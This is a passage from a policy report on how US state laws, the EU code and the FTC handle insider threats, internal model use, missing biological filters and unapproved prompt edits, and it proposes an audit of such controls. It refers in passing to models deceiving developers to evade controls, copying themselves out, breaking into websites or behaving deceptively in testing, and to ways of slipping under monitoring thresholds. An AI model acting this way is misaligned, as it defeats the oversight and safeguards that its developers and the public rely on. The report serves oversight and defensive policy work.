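California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a public collection of AI laws.

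Each of these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". It must also explain how the company stops insiders and outsiders from changing or copying unreleased model weights without permission. It doesn't have to explain equivalent protections for prompts or configuration flags.

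A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

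New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's. The two laws differ mainly in deadlines and enforcement.

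| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened |
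| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None in this law |

Both laws require a company to follow its own plan, but as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither sets a minimum standard for it. Suppose a company's framework lets engineers switch off a biological classifier on internal routes if their manager agrees. The state could fine the company if an engineer didn't ask the manager, but apparently not for choosing such a weak check. A company that promised two independent approvals would take on more legal risk than one that promised "appropriate oversight", so company lawyers have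 a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

Publication limits this somewhat, because customers and journalists can compare one company's framework with another's. Both laws also prohibit companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they follow their frameworks, but excuse statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

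Late changes weakened SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and took internal-use risk assessments out of the public disclosures. Removing protections for contractors matters here because they may be the first to notice that a filter is missing on the platform where they work.

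### The EU's code on insider threats

A company can sign the EU's voluntary code as a way of meeting its duties under the AI Act, or meet them by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Appendix 4.4 of the code covers insider threats. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, from an association of security professionals, lists its four requirements:

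- background checks on people who can, or might reasonably come to, read or change unreleased model weights or the systems that manage them
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks for tampering in training data

These are more specific than anything in the state laws, and the last would help against a planted loyalty. But none of them requires a second person to approve a prompt. The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines insider threats as either "hostile operations" by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, or accidental leaks of a model. It names senior management as a possible source, which is unusual and welcome. But the definition seems to leave out an engineer who weakens a safeguard to help a customer, since that engineer isn't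 hostile and hasn't leaked anything.

### Would these rules cover a staff-made bot or a political edit?

The state laws probably don't cover a bot or prompt edit unless it could contribute to a catastrophe. The Meta employee's celebrity bots and the 2025 edits to Grok's prompt did not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property, so a company could leave changes like these out of its framework and wouldn't have to report them as incidents.

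SB 53 requires a company to publish any general restrictions on a model's use when it releases a new or substantially modified model. This is the closest the law comes to covering usage policies, but its ban on false statements applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and the company's safety framework. A company could therefore publish a rule against impersonation, let its staff break it, and still comply with SB 53.

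The EU code is broader. One of its four specified risks is harmful manipulation, which includes strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations. It also tells signatories to consider hateful and false content when they look for other risks. A political edit to a chatbot with millions of users could plausibly fit. But the code also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can repeat a false claim about South Africa, so a company could reasonably argue either way.

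Consumer-protection law is more likely to cover these cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even when no one's life is at risk. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer-protection violations, in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

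An investigator could use those documents to compare what a company told its users with what its staff could do. If a company advertised that nobody could change its chatbot's prompt without review, and one engineer could, that would be a fairly clear case of deception. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair. That generally means the practice caused substantial harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh. Sexual conversations with teenagers might meet that test, but a slanted answer about a politician probably wouldn't, and the company could also raise a free-speech defence.

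The FTC's inquiries followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in testing, not staff edits. Neither xAI nor Meta was among the companies Curi named. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer law, alleging that it misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. So officials are willing to treat claims about AI safety as a consumer matter, but these actions don't test whether the same law covers a change made by an employee.

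### Would they cover a missing biological filter?

The state laws clearly cover expert-level help with a biological weapon, so a company's framework has to describe its safeguards against it. If the company promised classifiers on every route and one route had none, it would have violated its own framework.

The company might still not have to report the gap as an incident. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

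- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of model weights, leading to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, leading to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Only the last category can apply before anyone is harmed. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 confirms that late changes narrowed some of these categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". By that definition, a filter could be off for a year without starting the 15-day clock, unless a catastrophe followed. The gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms, where the company found no clearly concerning misuse, wouldn't have started it either.

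That leaves the three-monthly summaries. SB 53 was in force for about the last three months of the gap, but Anthropic couldn't have reported a risk it hadn't noticed, and its February assessment had overlooked the platforms. The ban on false statements wouldn't apply either if the company believed that assessment on reasonable grounds.

It is also somewhat unclear which rules cover contractors. SB 53's definition of "deployment" excludes access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and contractors who rate answers for training have that kind of access. Their access presumably counts as internal use, but the law doesn't define that term.

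The EU code handles this case better. Its definition of a model's "use" includes use by the company itself, and its definition of a model includes advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A signatory assessing biological risk therefore can't limit the assessment to the version it sells, but it still has to know that a version with few or no safeguards is running.

The federal government may go further. According to Curi, the government's new Super Intelligence Force has announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and fix incidents immediately. If "incident" includes cases where a safeguard was off but no known harm resulted, companies will have to disclose gaps that the state laws let them leave out of their incident reports.

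### What regulators can't see

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines these three frameworks and a proposed federal law, and identifies three gaps in how the rules handle models used inside a company.

One difficulty is that neither state law defines "extensively", so a company has to decide for itself when experiments become extensive internal use that the rules cover. This wouldn't have mattered much for Anthropic's platforms, where use was extensive by any definition. It matters more for a helpful-only model that a dozen people use, because the risk comes from the missing safeguards rather than the amount of use.

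The rules also call for assessments at fixed points, while staff change models continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company wouldn't have had to disclose any of the changes if it judged each one immaterial. A company can lose its safeguards in the same way, through a series of small exemptions.

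The third gap is in the information regulators receive. Under both state laws, companies send regulators summaries, not the underlying test results or logs, and regulators have no independent way to check the summaries. For a model used only inside the company, EU regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety processes, because detailed model reports are required only when a model is released. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data.

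This last criticism applies much more to an exempt internal route than to a public bot. Outsiders found the celebrity bots and the Grok edits by using the products, but they could not have found Anthropic's internal-use flag that way. The state laws therefore cover dangers that outsiders can't see, but they rely on the company to notice and describe them.

Kwon and Casper set out several possible remedies without endorsing one. The most useful one here would base legal duties on what a system does, including whether it runs with reduced safeguards, rather than on whether the company calls it research. Regulators could also require auditable records of every modification and inspect them periodically. Both remedies would need officials with the technical skill to understand the records.

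### Reporting means, motive and opportunity

The reporting template by Delaney and colleagues is meant to satisfy all three sets of rules, and it requires much more than they do. It divides the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity.

"Means" covers what an insider could do with the company's internal models that they couldn't do with public ones. The evidence includes trials of whether a model helps people plan a weapon, and tests of whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. "Motive" covers background checks, the number of people flagged as a concern, and any breaches of security rules, "whether or not malicious intent was established". This wording includes the careless and well-meaning staff whom the EU definition leaves out.

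Opportunity is the most relevant of the three for this purpose. A company would report how many employees and contractors have each type of access, how many can use models with reduced safeguards, whether it logs every interaction, and which sensitive operations need authorisation from more than one person. Here is how the company from the earlier inventory might fill in the counts, again with invented figures.

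| Type of access | Employees | Contractors | Of these, with reduced safeguards | Needs two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query a model | 3,000 | 8,000 | 8,042 | No |
| Fine-tune a model | 140 | 0 | 9 | No |
| Copy model weights | 9 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Change live prompts or flags | 65 | 5 | Not applicable | Yes, except in emergencies |

A regulator with no technical training could see that nearly three quarters of the people who can query a model have reduced safeguards, and ask why. But the figure is useful only if the company counts these people from its traffic. If it counted only people with an approved exemption, it could report 42 people and leave out all 8,000 contractors.

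The last row is an addition to the template, whose examples of access are querying, fine-tuning and weights. Under the template, a system prompt update is a minor change that doesn't by itself require a new report. That is sensible for catastrophic risk, where few prompt edits matter, but for a usage policy it leaves out permission to edit system prompts, which caused the most public trouble at xAI. The template also covers multi-party authorisation "for sensitive operations" without listing them, so a company could describe its strict rules for weights and not mention prompts. A better figure would be the share of last quarter's changes to prompts, flags and exemptions that a second person approved before release.

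Delaney and colleagues want a new report within 14 days if a serious, unforeseen incident undermines a company's argument that internal use is safe. Anthropic publicly described the gap on its platforms about four months after closing it. It may have told California sooner in a confidential summary, but the public cannot know whether it did.

### What to keep confidential

The template puts everything about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators. Delaney and colleagues reason that a malicious insider could use details of vetting, access rules and monitoring to evade them. They compare the annex to penetration test results, which companies rarely publish.

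They are right about some of these details. A dishonest tester who knew that an alert goes off after 50 flagged questions would stop at 49, and one who knew that reviewers read only 1% of testers' transcripts would expect to go unnoticed. Publishing the names of the people who approve exemptions would help anyone planning to bribe or threaten them.

But the public has reasons to want some of this information disclosed. California already exempts these summaries from its public records law, and officials there can't check them against the company's systems. If the public can't see them either, no one outside the company could notice an omission like Anthropic's. Companies could also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing lapses. The annex that keeps a monitoring rule secret would also hide the fact that nobody had reviewed an exemption for two years.

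A company could publish most of the useful figures about its controls without giving an insider much help in evading them. These include the number of people with reduced safeguards, the age of the oldest exemption, the share of changes with a second approval, and the number of failures in the last audit. An engineer who can bypass review already knows it, and learns nothing from a report that 4% of changes skipped approval last quarter. The company would give names, thresholds, detection methods and any unfixed weaknesses only to regulators. Once it had fixed a weakness, it could publish an account of it, as Anthropic did with the feedback platforms.

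A published count could still attract attackers in some cases. If a report reveals that only three people can change a biological classifier, a hostile government knows it needs to compromise only one of them. A range, such as "fewer than ten", would avoid most of that problem.

### A short audit

Published figures depend on the company's own counting, so someone outside the company has to test the controls. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030. The enacted law doesn't require audits, but companies must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask for audit results without a new law.

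A company could also require an audit of its biological safeguards in its own framework. Under both state laws, it would then be liable for skipping the audit, and a regulator could enforce the requirement.

The auditor should meet the EU code's definition of "independent external", which means that the auditor doesn't depend on the company financially or managerially and that the company has no control over the auditor's conclusions. The company shouldn't learn in advance which routes, accounts or engineers the auditor will choose, or it could prepare them, as the managers at Y-12 prepared their guards.

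| Test | What the auditor does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Live prompts | Picks 60 recent changes at random from what the servers are running and looks for each approval | Any change without a matching approval from someone other than its author |
| Oldest exemptions | Lists the ten oldest and contacts their owners | No end date, no current owner, or more users than the company approved |
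| Test requests | Sends the harmless test phrase down every route from an ordinary account | An answer on a route with no valid exemption, or a missing log entry on any route |
| Unapproved change | Has an engineer try to release a harmless edit without approval | The edit reaches even one user |

For the first test, the list of changes has to come from the servers, because a list from the approval system would leave out any change that bypassed that system. The approved text must match the live text exactly. An emergency change passes if two reviewers approved it within the company's time limit.

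The sample would probably catch a common problem but could miss a rare one. If 5% of changes lacked approval, 60 random changes would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved change. If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 45%. So a clean result means unapproved changes are probably uncommon, and even one in the sample is reason to investigate further.

The auditor should also compare the list of exemptions with the traffic. An account or route where a classifier isn't running and no exemption is recorded is a more serious failure than an old exemption, because nobody has decided to accept the risk. The test requests should reveal most of these routes.

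The fourth test needs some care because it involves trying to change a live product. A board member and the head of the on-call team agree to it beforehand. The auditor uses a small edit, such as a blank line at the end of the prompt, and asks an engineer with deployment permission to try releasing it in four ways: using the normal tool without an approval, changing the server's settings directly, having an AI agent do it, and approving the release from a second account. The auditor then repeats the test with an executive's account.

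If the software refuses every attempt and alerts the monitoring team, the company passes. If the edit goes live but the automatic check reverses it within five minutes, the approval control has failed but the live check has worked, and the company should report both results. The worst outcome is that the blank line is still there the next morning and nobody has asked about it. Someone could then have made a harmful edit, as an unknown editor did to Grok in May 2025, and the company should suspend direct access to its live prompts until it has found and closed the route.
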